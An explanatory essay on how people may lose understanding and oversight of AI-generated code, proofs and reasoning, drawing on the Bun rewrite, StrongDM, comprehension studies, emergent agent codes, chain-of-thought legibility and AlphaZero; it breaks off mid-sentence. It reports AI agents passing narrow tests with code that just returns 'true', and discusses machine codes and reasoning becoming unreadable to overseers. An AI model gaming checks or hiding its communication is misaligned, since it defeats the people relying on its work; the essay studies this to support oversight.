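# Human Loss of Understanding and Oversight of Machine-Generated Outputs

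## What it means to understand, check and oversee a machine's output

AI systems now write computer programs, mathematical proofs, reports and recommendations faster than anyone can read them. A loss of human understanding and oversight would mean that people could no longer follow these outputs, judge them, or stop the bad ones. Software engineers, philosophers, lawyers and AI safety researchers have each studied parts of this risk, usually under their own names.

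Some of the most concrete cases come from software, including a very large one described in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). Bun runs JavaScript code and has over 22 million downloads a month. Sumner, who created Bun and now works at the AI company Anthropic, used copies of Anthropic's Claude model to translate it from the programming language Zig into another language, Rust, over 11 days in May 2026. At the peak, about 64 copies ran at once and produced some 1,300 lines of code a minute. The change that Sumner merged into Bun's main version added just over a million lines.

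Suppose an AI system writes a 2,000-line change to a company's billing software. The change passes all its tests, but nobody at the company can explain why it is designed the way it is. A manager must decide whether to deploy it, and may or may not be in a position to refuse.

### Understanding, checking, relying, overseeing

Understanding the billing change means grasping how it works and why it is right, well enough to explain it, adapt it and predict where it will fail. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) reports that philosophers have described understanding in similar terms, as grasping connections, giving explanations and handling novelty. *Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) offers an older and sharper test for programs. It argues that the main product of programming is a "theory" in the programmers' heads, and that the program text is secondary.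 Someone who has the theory can say what in the world each part of the program deals with, justify why each part is as it is, and see how a new demand fits the existing design. An engineer who understood the billing change could point to the lines that handle refunds, explain why refunds take a separate path, and say where a new tax should go.

Naur doubted that documents could convey this knowledge. In one of his cases, a group that had written a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, gave a second group the annotated code and extensive written discussion of the design. The second group was to extend the compiler to a slightly larger language. In several major cases, it proposed patches that ignored facilities the documentation discussed at length, and that would have destroyed the simplicity of the design. The first group saw the problem instantly. *Understanding-First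 AI Engineering* (2026) similarly argues that a repository containing an answer is a resource, but that a community understands the answer only when people can connect it with their own abilities. By the same account, how much understanding is enough depends on who needs it and for what. The manager needs less than the engineer who will have to repair the billing program at night.

Checking means establishing that an output is correct or acceptable, and a person can do it without understanding the output. A test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones, so anyone can see whether the program passed without reading its code. Checks vary greatly in strength. McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, reports that AI agents at his software company, StrongDM, passed narrowly written tests with code that just returned "true". One of the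 strongest checks is formal verification, in which a computer confirms that each step of a proof about the program follows from stated rules.

Bun's test suite lies somewhere between. It makes over a million checks, and Sumner merged the translation only after all of them had passed on every platform. The translation still introduced 19 known errors, which the team has since fixed. Most of them came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently. For example, one kind of built-in sanity check in Rust is removed from the version that ships to users, along with any work the code does inside it. Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, objected that the same tests had failed to catch the bugs in the old code, so passing them gave little assurance about a million unreviewed lines of new code. Kelley called the lines unreviewed, but other copies of Claude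 had reviewed them with instructions to find faults. The 19 errors support his point about the tests, although they are few for a change of that size and there may be others that nobody has found.

Relying on an output means acting on it as though it were right. The company relies on the billing change from the first invoice it sends, whether or not anyone has checked or understood the change. Naur called a program "dead" once the team that held its theory had broken up, and he observed that a dead program may keep running and giving useful results. People notice the problem only when someone asks for a modification and nobody can respond intelligently.

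Oversight adds the power to intervene. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, define it as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with the authority to influence its operation or its effects. They propose four conditions for effective oversight:

- causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference;
- epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the risk and about what would reduce it;
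- self-control, which a job too dull to hold anyone's attention can undermine;
- fitting intentions, that is, wanting to reduce the risk.

A manager whose "reject" button does nothing, or whose objections the company ignores by default, has only what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option.

They do not require perfect knowledge, so a person can oversee an output without fully understanding it. The manager can reject the billing change because nobody can explain it. LLVM, an open-source compiler project, has made this a policy. Contributors who use AI must read the generated code themselves and be able to answer questions about it, and maintainers may send back a change that is not worth the time it takes to review. A person can also understand an output without overseeing it, as when an engineer follows every line of the billing change but has no say over its release.

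### Three separate losses

Complaints that people are "losing control" of what machines produce tend to conflate three events, each of which can happen without the others. Outputs can exceed the abilities of the people who have to judge them. People can lose the skill to judge outputs, or never acquire it. An organisation can also remove people from the process, regardless of their ability.

Bun is a case of outgrowth. The team that maintained the original program still had its skills, and Sumner watched over the work for most of the 11 days and merged it himself, but no one could read it all. Liu (2026), a programmer who wrote about the change two days after the merge, warned that an engineer investigating a strange fault six months later would face a system that nobody had ever truly understood.

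Drivers who use satellite navigation can lose skill even though they still control the car and the route on the screen is about as legible as a machine's output can be. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) cites a study by Dahmani and Bohbot that linked habitual GPS use to worse spatial memory.

At StrongDM, McCarthy's team of three engineers worked under the rule that "Code must not be reviewed by humans". They had written "hands off" into their charter on the first day, on a hunch, to see how far they could get. Nothing in his account suggests that the code was too difficult for them or that they had forgotten how to read it. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) identifies the legal difficulty, which is that existing frameworks assume someone looked at the work.

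Distinguishing these problems matters because they call for different remedies. Clearer code helps people who have too much output to review, but not people whose employer has forbidden them to look at it. Practice can restore a reviewer's skill, but it doesn't reduce the amount of code to review.

When developers lose their understanding of code, they can also lose the ability to oversee it. Developers in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) described AI producing code faster than they could understand it, and some handed the repairs back to the AI because people could no longer follow what was wrong. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) suggests a similar cycle, in which developers who no longer understand their systems come to depend on AI for decisions they cannot evaluate.

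### The capability–comprehension gap

*Position* (Lin, Ge and colleagues, 2026) calls this circle the capability–comprehension gap. The gap opens when people perform better with AI help while their own understanding of the task deteriorates. An AI system that delivers a finished product removes the intermediate steps at which a person would have stated assumptions, tried awkward cases or noticed missing evidence, and the user stops checking once the answer sounds right. In routine work nobody notices the deterioration, because the AI makes up for what the user no longer knows. The paper calls for a minimum level of human understanding wherever people answer for the work of AI systems.

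A customer with an unusual tax status may then receive a wrong invoice, and the team has to work out which assumption in the billing change has failed. Lin and colleagues claim that in such unusual situations oversight often collapses at a threshold rather than declining steadily. They add that a person "in the loop" is a safeguard only if that person could recover control, which depends on interface design and institutions as well as transparency. In their view, more reliable AI doesn't remove the problem, because rarer failures give people fewer chances to practise.

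The proposed "cognitive integrity threshold" is the least understanding a person in a given role needs to find faults in a plausible output, reconstruct the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognise when to stop and escalate. Strength in one of these abilities does not make up for weakness in another. The threshold is lower than the ability to do the whole job by hand. A developer may forget a programming language's syntax as long as she can reason about how the program fails and about its invariants, the conditions that must stay true throughout. Falling below the threshold is different from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion against the evidence, because a sceptical reviewer may still lack the knowledge to correct the output.

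Lin and colleagues list tests that could measure this, which people would take without AI help, but they give no number and no data of their own. One test for software is to plant bugs in the code and ask the person responsible for it to diagnose them. Oertel and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 35 students, academic staff and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short Java method by hand, produced another with a chatbot's help, and read only the description of a third. The experimenters then planted four errors in each of the participant's two methods and five in a ready-made solution to the third task, and asked the participant to find them unaided.

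| Code | Planted errors found | Estimated time per error |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds |
| Produced with the chatbot | 80% | 41.6 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds |

The chatbot had cut the average programming time from nearly 25 minutes to under 15. The same people therefore produced code faster with the chatbot but understood it less well, even though the programs were short enough to read in a few minutes. The effect is modest. The difference in time between handwritten and chatbot-assisted code only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.043), and a single session cannot show the decline in understanding over months that Lin and colleagues predict. The participants' ratings of their own understanding are perhaps more telling. Of the 33 who gave ratings, 18 gave both programs the same mark, which suggests that people may not notice when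 they understand code less well.

Researchers can measure retained understanding, at least for small programs, but they have yet to locate a threshold below which oversight fails. Oertel and colleagues found three levels of comprehension across three conditions and no sharp drop, but they did not set out to find one. To locate a threshold, researchers would have to vary how much people delegate over a long period, stage anomalies, and record the test score below which people start failing to recover from them. This matters because an organisation would get some warning if oversight declined gradually, whereas the first sign of a sudden collapse may be an accident.

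### The argument for losing oversight

The worry as a whole amounts to an argument with five premises.

1. AI outputs increasingly exceed what people can follow.
2. Using AI weakens the skills that people need to judge those outputs.
3. Reviewers who lack understanding are a poor check.
4. The resulting dependence on AI is hard to reverse.
5. Help from other machines does not close the gap.

Therefore people lose effective oversight.

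Either overwhelming output or weakened skill would be enough, independently of the other, to leave a reviewer without understanding. The claim that such reviewers oversee poorly links understanding to oversight, but a manager with excellent tests might govern the billing change perfectly well without an explanation of it. Without the premise about dependence, the loss could be temporary, since a company that got into trouble could go back to having people write the code. For the premise about machine help to hold, a remedy already in use must be inadequate. Practitioners in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* describe AI as both a cause of lost understanding and a way to regain it, for instance by having it explain unfamiliar code.

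StrongDM's rule does not fit any of this, because an organisation can choose to give up human review of its code even if all five premises are false.

The hypothesis of gradual disempowerment predicts marginalisation, the loss of human influence over what happens. Even a sound argument that people lose oversight of machine outputs would not show this by itself. The outputs that nobody oversees would also have to include decisions that shape an economy or a state, and they would have to drift away from what people want. Elections, courts, ownership and other means of human influence would then have to fail to correct the drift.

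### What is old and what would be new

Nobody understands most of the technology they use. An airline passenger cannot explain a jet engine but trusts that some engineer can. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) points out that developers have long built on libraries they did not fully understand and copied solutions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site, without understanding them. The compiler in Naur's story decayed without any AI involved. After programmers had changed it for about ten years without guidance from the original group, its structure was still visible but had been made useless by shapeless additions.

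In all these cases, however, somebody once understood the thing. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* observes that a person who writes even messy code from scratch builds at least a partial mental model of it, whereas a person who accepts generated code may not. AI poses a new problem only if nobody has ever understood the output. In Naur's terms, such a program would be dead from the start. He also thought it strictly impossible to rebuild a program's theory from its documentation alone, and advised teams to discard the program text and solve the problem afresh.

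Bun does not meet this condition. Sumner chose a line-for-line translation so that the team could keep maintaining the program, and much of what it knew about the old design should still apply to the new code. Liu's description of a system that no one has ever understood is therefore too strong for Bun. The billing change fits better, because its design is new and has no human author.

Even if nobody understands the change in that case, a patient engineer could work through its 2,000 lines. Teams in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* knowingly put off understanding the code because it worked and they wanted to keep moving, and a company in that position can still decide to have someone read it. It would not have that choice if experts could not follow the output however long they had. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) raises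 that possibility for the most advanced AI systems themselves. People may be unable to tell whether they understand such a system well enough, and knowing that they can't tell may itself be useful to whoever has to decide whether the system is safe.

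## Whether machine-made texts and artefacts could become unreadable to people

With enough time, people could read the billing change, but more time would not make every output readable. A text or device can be unreadable for at least five reasons, which call for different remedies.

| Reason | Would more time cure it? | Would teaching? | Would translation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Yes, within a lifetime | Slightly, by making the reader faster | A summary helps, if the reader can trust it |
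| Total volume | No, because more keeps arriving | Slightly | Summaries help, with the same proviso |
| Missing context | Only if records survive | Yes, if someone still knows the context | No |
| Unfamiliar concepts | Sometimes | Yes, if the concept is teachable | Only with a long explanation attached |
| Private notation | Yes, given enough text to compare | Yes, if someone knows the notation | Yes |

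Many short outputs are in one respect easier to check than one long one, because a reader can sample them. If an insurer's AI system writes 50,000 letters a day, a clerk can learn a good deal about them by reading 200 chosen at random. Sampling is a poor way to check a long proof, because a single false step can ruin it. Reading speed also limits how much one person can check. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would finish about 44 million words a year, and would need more than 2,000 years to read a hundred billion. Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues note in *Machine Culture* (2023) that some language models have trained on hundreds of billions of words.

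Readers can know every word of a text and still not understand it because they lack the context. An instruction to "apply the March exception to group 4" is plain English and could be translated into plain French, but only someone who knows what happened in March can say what it means. Private notation can hide quite ordinary content, much as Morse code hides a soup recipe from anyone who doesn't know the code. Other texts are hard because of their subject, and most readers can't follow a paper on quantum field theory even if it is in good English. AI-written proofs that mathematicians struggle to follow may have several of these problems at once.

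### Interpreting the work of superior minds

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang imagined an extreme case in "Catching crumbs from the table" (2000), a short story in *Nature*. It is written as an editorial in a scientific journal that last received original research 25 years earlier. "Metahumans", who received a gene therapy before birth that altered their brains, now do the important science and share it by "digital neural transfer", which ordinary brains cannot receive. Human scientists have turned to hermeneutics, or interpretation. They decipher metahuman texts, take apart metahuman devices, and observe metahuman laboratories from a distance.

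The texts reach human readers in cryptic translations that are probably at least partly accurate. The readers' best result is a decipherment, confirmed by experiments, of ten-year-old papers on the genetics of tissue compatibility. Such experiments can show that a claim extracted from the text is true, but not that the reader has extracted everything or why the author thought of looking there. The ten-year delay would also make such readings useless to anyone who wanted to stop a dangerous project.

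A device is easier to study in one way, since it works by physical means that an investigator can test even if its maker never explains them. Chiang's scientists study the crystal structure of household nanotechnology and learn from it how machines might assemble molecules. They can hope to work out how a device operates, but they will have more trouble working out what it is for, which alternatives its designers rejected, and under what conditions they expected it to fail. Knowledge of this second kind is roughly Naur's "theory" of a program, which his second group of compiler writers could not get from documents.

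The human scientists learn least by observing from a distance. They detect neutrinos from a giant collider under the Gobi desert, so they know something is happening there, but they don't know its purpose. Their portable neutrino detector is also a metahuman device, and they don't know how it works.

The imaginary editorial defends all this against critics who compare it to Native Americans researching bronze smelting when European steel was already available. It argues that humans are not competing with metahumans and may notice uses the metahumans overlook, such as a therapy that would let ordinary people gradually raise their intelligence. This is a decent defence of curiosity, but it doesn't help with oversight, since the editorial never suggests that humans could judge or prevent a metahuman project.

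In 4gravitons' *Science as Hermeneutics*, a theoretical physicist finds Chiang's story oddly familiar. Physicists who calculate the probabilities of particle collisions often use a slow, old method, look for patterns in the resulting formulas, and turn the patterns into shortcuts. They can prove some patterns and tentatively assume others. Unlike Chiang's scientists, though, they can produce as many correct formulas as they like and know what each one describes, because people invented the slow method and understand it.

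### What makes a script readable

Linear A and Linear B, two related scripts from Bronze Age Greece and Crete, are real examples of writing that nobody could read. Michael Ventris deciphered Linear B in 1952, but Linear A remains unread.

Ventris had several thousand clay tablets, enough to count how often signs occurred and in which positions. The classicist Alice Kober had already noticed sets of words that began alike and ended differently, which suggested a language with grammatical endings. From such patterns Ventris built a grid of signs that seemed to share a consonant or a vowel, before he knew how any of them sounded. He then guessed that certain words found only on the Cretan tablets were place names such as Knossos and Amnisos. When he applied the sounds implied by this guess to other words, many of them could be read as an early form of Greek, a language that scholars knew well.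 A newly excavated tablet that listed vessels next to small drawings of them confirmed his readings. With Ventris's sound values, the words for three-handled, four-handled and handleless jars stood beside drawings with the right number of handles.

Linear A shares many signs with Linear B, so scholars can roughly pronounce much of it, but they still don't know what language it records. The surviving corpus is also far smaller than Linear B's, at around 1,400 inscriptions, most of them very short. Scholars can still infer some meaning from how scribes used the tablets. The word *ku-ro* stands before numbers that equal the sum of the entries above, so it almost certainly means "total".

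By these standards, most machine notations should be closer to Linear B. An AI system can produce as much text as an interpreter wants, and the interpreter can change the system's situation and see how its messages change, which is impossible when the writers are dead. A system that learned from human writing also starts from known languages. The main difficulty is the context of use, because a machine's messages might refer to features of its task for which people have no word. Linear B tablets, by contrast, recorded sheep, oil and jars, which are familiar to modern readers.

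### Codes that AI agents develop among themselves

The best-known supposed case of a secret machine language dates from 2017. Facebook researchers trained chatbots to bargain over books, hats and balls, first on human dialogues and then by having them bargain with each other. The second stage rewarded a bot for the items it won but not for writing proper English. When both bots kept learning, their messages drifted into repetitive strings of English words. Many newspapers reported that Facebook had shut the bots down in alarm because they had invented a language.

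The researchers wanted bots that could bargain with people, so they changed the training to keep the English intact. One of them, Dhruv Batra, objected publicly that changing an experiment's settings is not the same as shutting down an AI. The repetitions may have stood for quantities, but nobody showed that they carried rich hidden content. The episode did show that readability declines when training doesn't reward it.

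Other researchers deliberately produce such codes to study them, in a field called emergent communication. They give several agents a shared task and a channel with no fixed meanings, and let the agents develop a code by trial and error. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes the resulting protocols as shaped for efficiency and high compression, with little emphasis on human readability. Some methods can translate these codes into human language without any matched pairs of sentences. These methods work better when the agents' task is varied, such as telling apart images from many overlapping categories, because the code then resembles natural language more closely.

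There is little evidence on how readable the codes are. *Interpretable Emergent Language Using Inter-Agent Transformers* (2025) calls its agents' language human-understandable. Its test was a small simulated rescue, where the agents saved 65% of survivors against a baseline's 34% with no obstacles, and 39% against 32% with one. These figures measure how well the agents cooperated, not whether a person could follow their messages. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) offers an algorithm for extracting recurring patterns from agents' messages, and notes that researchers have not yet studied the interpretation of such messages extensively.

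It is also unclear whether anyone will want these codes outside the laboratory. According to *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (2024), nobody had yet shown that such codes beat other methods in a real-world task. Agents built on language models can write to each other in English instead.

If the codes did spread, people would need better tools to interpret them as the systems grew. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) proposes three stages. For small systems, researchers would switch off parts of the agents or corrupt their messages and watch the effect. For medium ones, they would show a language model examples of what the agents did in each situation and ask it to describe the code. For large ones, they would train a dedicated model on the agents' messages and human text to translate between the two. People would then depend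 on a translator they could not easily check, much as Chiang's scientists depend on their neutrino detector.

### Whether models' written reasoning stays readable

Many current language models write out intermediate steps, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. People can read these steps to see how a model arrived at its answer, which makes the steps important for oversight. But training mostly rewards the final answer, so the steps could become unreadable for the same reason the Facebook bots' English did.

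There are signs that the reasoning AI models write can become hard for people to read. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *LLM Readability as a Tool*, quotes a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek that its model R1-Zero had trouble with "poorer readability, and language mixing". DeepSeek then gave the successor, R1, some human-friendly examples at the start of its training, partly to make the reasoning easier to read. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a project from late 2025, trained small models on mathematics problems under various conditions. Several of the resulting models were highly accurate although their reasoning contained nonsensical fragments, which shows that correct answers do not guarantee readable reasoning.

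It is less clear whether more capable models are harder to follow in general. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 openly available models on mathematics, science and law-school logic questions. They showed two much weaker models progressively longer opening sections of each piece and recorded how often the weak models then reached the right answer. The idea is that clear reasoning helps a weak reader at every stage, while reasoning that skips steps helps only a reader who could have filled them in.

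The more accurate of the 12 models tended to help the weak readers slightly less (a correlation of −0.35), but with so few models this could easily be due to chance. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, was near the bottom for helpfulness, while Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which were also among the most accurate, came first and third.

Models that wrote briefly tended to leave out steps that weak readers needed, while models that included those steps wrote at great length. OpenReasoning-32B, one of the most helpful models, averaged 5,716 tokens (words or parts of words) per problem, compared with 686 for the concise Gemma-12B. A person with hundreds of problems to review might prefer the shorter text but be unable to follow it.

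Roytburg and colleagues used models as readers, so their results apply to people only by analogy. They also had to leave out the leading commercial models, whose providers release only summaries of the reasoning. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the original reasoning is still readable. On the public evidence, written reasoning can become less readable during training, but nothing suggests that it must. The loss has so far come with training choices that developers can change.

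### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Unfamiliar concepts are a deeper obstacle than unfamiliar notation, because a reader could have a perfect translation and still not understand the idea. The best test so far comes from chess. DeepMind's program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find concepts in AlphaZero that humans lacked and teach them to some of the world's best players.

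Schut and colleagues started from positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, chose different moves. In each position, they compared AlphaZero's preferred line of play with inferior lines it had considered and rejected. AlphaZero represents each position as a long list of numbers, *z*. The researchers looked for a second list, *v*, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that *v · z* was at least as high along the preferred line as along the rejected ones. (For plans that work by preventing something, they reversed the inequality.) Such a *v* represents a candidate concept, something that the preferred line increases and the others do not.

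Many candidate concepts were already familiar or fitted only a single position, so the researchers applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves for the concept, trained it on examples, and checked whether it improved on new positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter tested for novelty by checking whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct the concept better than patterns from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

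Four grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, then took part. Each first attempted puzzles on three or four of the concepts, with four puzzles per concept. After seeing AlphaZero's solutions and part of its calculations, they attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. A move counted as correct if AlphaZero would have played it.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles in each test |
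|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

In one successful case, AlphaZero's plan was to provoke a small weakness in the opponent's pawns before retreating a bishop, which made a later queen sacrifice possible. The grandmaster missed the plan in all four of its first puzzles but found it in two of the four new ones. With another concept, playing for space while behind in material, the player found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but rejected its move in a later one, and Schut and colleagues concluded that the player had probably not learned the idea. They suspect that human players have firm habits about what matters in a position, such as bringing the king to safety early, and that AlphaZero weighs such things more freely.

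All four grandmasters improved, but the numbers are tiny, and the fourth player's gain was a single extra puzzle. The players were tested on different puzzles before and after the teaching, the two sets may have differed in difficulty, and no comparison group practised on ordinary puzzles. Schut and colleagues also taught only concepts that another program had been able to learn from examples and that their simple mathematical form could capture. The study therefore makes it plausible that outstanding experts can learn some superhuman knowledge, but it does not show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge they could learn. The 97.6% figure does not indicate this either, since many of the discarded concepts may have been things that chess players already know.

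### Are some truths closed to human minds?

The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in "Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?" (1989) that some truths are beyond human minds. He called a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to grasp that property. A monkey, for example, could never learn what an electron is. McGinn saw no reason why humans should be exempt, and he thought they were closed to the property of the brain that produces consciousness. People are aware of consciousness only through introspection and of the brain only through observation, and he thought neither could lead them to a concept that connects the two. He did not think the connection was magical, and he thought another kind of mind might understand it easily.

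The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", who can understand anything that can be explained. His argument borrows from the theory of computation, in which any general-purpose computer can perform every calculation that another can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks the human mind is universal in a similar way, so a superior mind could only be faster or have more memory, and people can make up for both with computers and other aids. He doesn't think monkeys' inability to understand what people can shows that people have a similar limit, because monkeys never acquired this universality. He considers it an appeal to the supernatural to claim that something has an explanation people could never grasp, even with such aids.

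Deutsch's argument is most open to doubt where it moves from calculating to understanding. AlphaFold is an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. With enough paper and time, a person could carry out its calculations by hand and arrive at the right shape without any idea why it was right. Deutsch can answer that understanding is a kind of computation that a human brain could also perform, but then he has to show that this holds for every explanation and every human brain.

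McGinn's difficulty is that people cannot tell closure from a problem they have not yet solved. People can say that monkeys cannot grasp electrons because people understand electrons, but nobody can judge human limits in this way. The grandmasters' results slightly support Deutsch, since some of the world's best players partly learned, within one study, ideas that had seemed unnatural to them. But the results concern chess, a game that people invented.

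The dispute may matter less for oversight than it seems. An able student might be able to learn a certain concept in ordinary, easy steps, but only over 200 years. McGinn would have to say that people are not closed to this concept, since their ways of forming concepts do lead to it. Deutsch would also count it as comprehensible, given a longer life or better aids. Yet no living person would ever understand it, and a regulator judging a machine's proposal based on it would be no better off than if she were closed to it in principle.

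People could try to divide the concept among ten specialists, who would each spend 20 years on one part. Together, the specialists might then check the machine's work. But if understanding means grasping how things connect, probably none of them would understand the concept.

The more promising way out is to shorten the concept. Europe's best mathematicians took decades to work out calculus, and teenagers now learn the basics in a year. *Machine Culture* describes information as compressible if some rule is shorter than a full list of the data. A good teacher can shorten the 200 years if they consist of roundabout routes to a simple principle, but nobody can if they consist of detail that follows no shorter rule. How much machine knowledge can be compressed enough for a person to learn is an empirical question with no general answer yet.

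### Machine culture

Even where people could read what machines make, they may end up surrounded by things that nobody made for human readers. Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues describe how this could happen through machine culture, which they define as culture that machines mediate or generate. Their framework comes from the study of cultural evolution. Machines now take part in all three processes that this field uses to explain cultural change, which are variation (new ideas and practices appear), transmission (people pass them on) and selection (some spread and others die out).

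The paper's clearest example of new variation is the board game Go. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, helped by a move that the program estimated a human would play once in 10,000 times. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, trained without human games, playing 4.9 million games against itself in three days. Such systems can arrive at solutions that the paper calls "culturally alien", but people could still read them. The quality of professional players' decisions had hardly improved between 1950 and 2016, but it rose sharply after the match. Players copied AlphaGo and also began to invent moves unlike either the old human ones or the program's.

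Chatbots contribute to transmission when people learn from them, and recommender systems contribute to selection when they filter what people see. People also exert selection on AI when they choose which products to use and rate answers during training.

For a machine's discovery to remain in human culture, people have to be able to learn it and hand it on. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues tested this with 1,155 participants in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025). Each player chose ten moves through a network of links worth between −50 and +400 points. People tend to avoid the best strategy, which was to accept early losses to reach the most valuable links. The players formed 30 populations of five successive generations, and from the second generation on, each player picked a member of the previous generation to learn from. In half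 the populations, the first generation included three programs that had trained on 1,000 networks in the time a person needed for six.

Of the 600 people in populations without machines, one discovered the best strategy. In all 15 populations with machines, people learned it from the programs, and in 9 of them it survived to the last generation, long after the machines were gone. Between about 30% and 50% of the players in each later generation could state the strategy in words, so many had understood it as well as copied it. In an earlier study from 2022, however, people imitated a better but unintuitive solution from an AI, but later learners did not take it up, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project*.

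The strategy in the 2025 experiment is easy to pass on because it fits into one sentence. In a simulation of the same set-up, machines made a lasting difference only when a strategy was hard for people to discover and no more than moderately hard to pass on. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues judge that what AlphaFold has learned is too hard to pass on for now, because its success has not given biologists new intuitions about how proteins fold. Scientists still depend on AlphaFold to make the predictions they use.

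Items that machines can read and people cannot would therefore have an advantage under fairly specific conditions, such as when other machines do most of the reading (for example, when a system trains on text that another system wrote) or when users care more about accurate predictions than about reasons. People need compressed knowledge, such as theories, because they cannot learn or pass on masses of raw data. Machines can handle far more data, so they need less compression, and rules that exist mainly to help people remember become less useful. *Machine Culture* suggests that biologists might spend more effort on collecting protein structures to improve the next AlphaFold and less on refining theories of how atoms interact.

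Where people remain the audience, there is pressure to keep machine outputs readable. Users give higher ratings to answers they can follow, although they also favour pleasing ones, and a customer who cannot read a report may buy from someone else. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) predicts that machines' ways of deciding and passing things on will be partly incommensurable with human ones, and some writers on gradual disempowerment go further and predict a culture whose meanings people cannot grasp. The experiments so far do not strongly support either prediction, since participants learned quickly from machines when the lesson was short and the benefit was obvious. However, they had a reason to learn, because they earned more points by playing the game themselves. A biologist who can get a protein's shape from AlphaFold in minutes has less reason to work out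 why it folds that way.

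## AI-written mathematical proofs that experts struggle to understand

A biologist can use a protein's shape without knowing why the protein folds that way, but mathematicians have traditionally expected a proof to show both that a claim is true and why. For most of history, the only way to check a long proof was to follow it, so mathematicians rarely knew that a proof was correct without also understanding it. Computers can now check proofs that nobody follows. Mathematics is therefore the clearest place to see what happens when people know that an output is correct but do not understand it.

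### The four-colour theorem

The dispute over proofs that people cannot fully check began long before AI systems wrote proofs. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions always differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer. If some map needed five colours, they reasoned, there would be a smallest such map. They listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions and showed that this smallest map must contain at least one. For each arrangement, a computer confirmed that any map that contained it and needed five colours could be reduced to a smaller map that also needed five. The smallest map therefore could not exist. Mathematicians could follow this plan, but nobody could work through all the computer's cases by hand.

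The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in "The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance" (1979) that a traditional proof must be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through it from beginning to end and see that it is right. He objected that anyone who accepted the four-colour theorem relied partly on an experiment with a machine, much as a physicist relies on experiments. He imagined Martian mathematicians who revere a genius called Simon. Simon at first proves his results in the usual way, but later he only reports that he has verified proofs too long to write out, and eventually "Simon says" counts as a proof on Mars. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer had the same form, and differed only because people have good evidence that computers are reliable.

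Another philosopher, Paul Teller, replied in "Computer Proof" (1980) that surveyability concerns how people check a proof, not what a proof is. He thought mathematicians had found a new way of checking proofs without changing their idea of proof. Most mathematicians came to act as if Teller were right. According to Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, confidence in the theorem grew over the years, and almost everyone accepted it after other mathematicians found a simpler proof, though that proof also needed a computer.

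In "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics" (1994), William Thurston, one of the leading geometers of his time, argued that the controversy over the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem reflected a desire to understand why the theorem was true, which few people doubted. He held that a mathematician's job is to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only one way to do this. He had learned this early in his career. In the 1970s he proved theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, so quickly and in such a forbidding style that other mathematicians soon left the field, although many good questions remained. He later put much more effort into lectures and background material that let others join in.

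A perfectly reliable checker would answer Tymoczko's worry, but it would do nothing for Thurston's.

### What a computer-checked proof establishes

Lean, a programming language for writing formal proofs, is the checker that most mathematicians now use. An author first defines every object involved, usually with the help of a shared library, then writes the statement, which is the exact claim to be proved, and then the proof, all in code. A small program at the core of Lean accepts the proof only if each step follows, under fixed rules, from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. A careful reader also checks that the author has added no new axioms and has left no step marked "sorry", Lean's keyword for a gap.

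A proof that passes a formal proof checker is about as certain as anything people know, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The mathematician Terence Tao told Live Science that AI systems are better at sounding right than at being right, but that making them write in a formal language "in principle, solves most of the problem".

Lean's guarantee, however, covers only the statement as the author wrote it. Fermat's last theorem implies that two cubes of positive whole numbers never add up to another cube. Suppose that somebody asks an AI system to look for a counterexample and writes the claim like this:

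```
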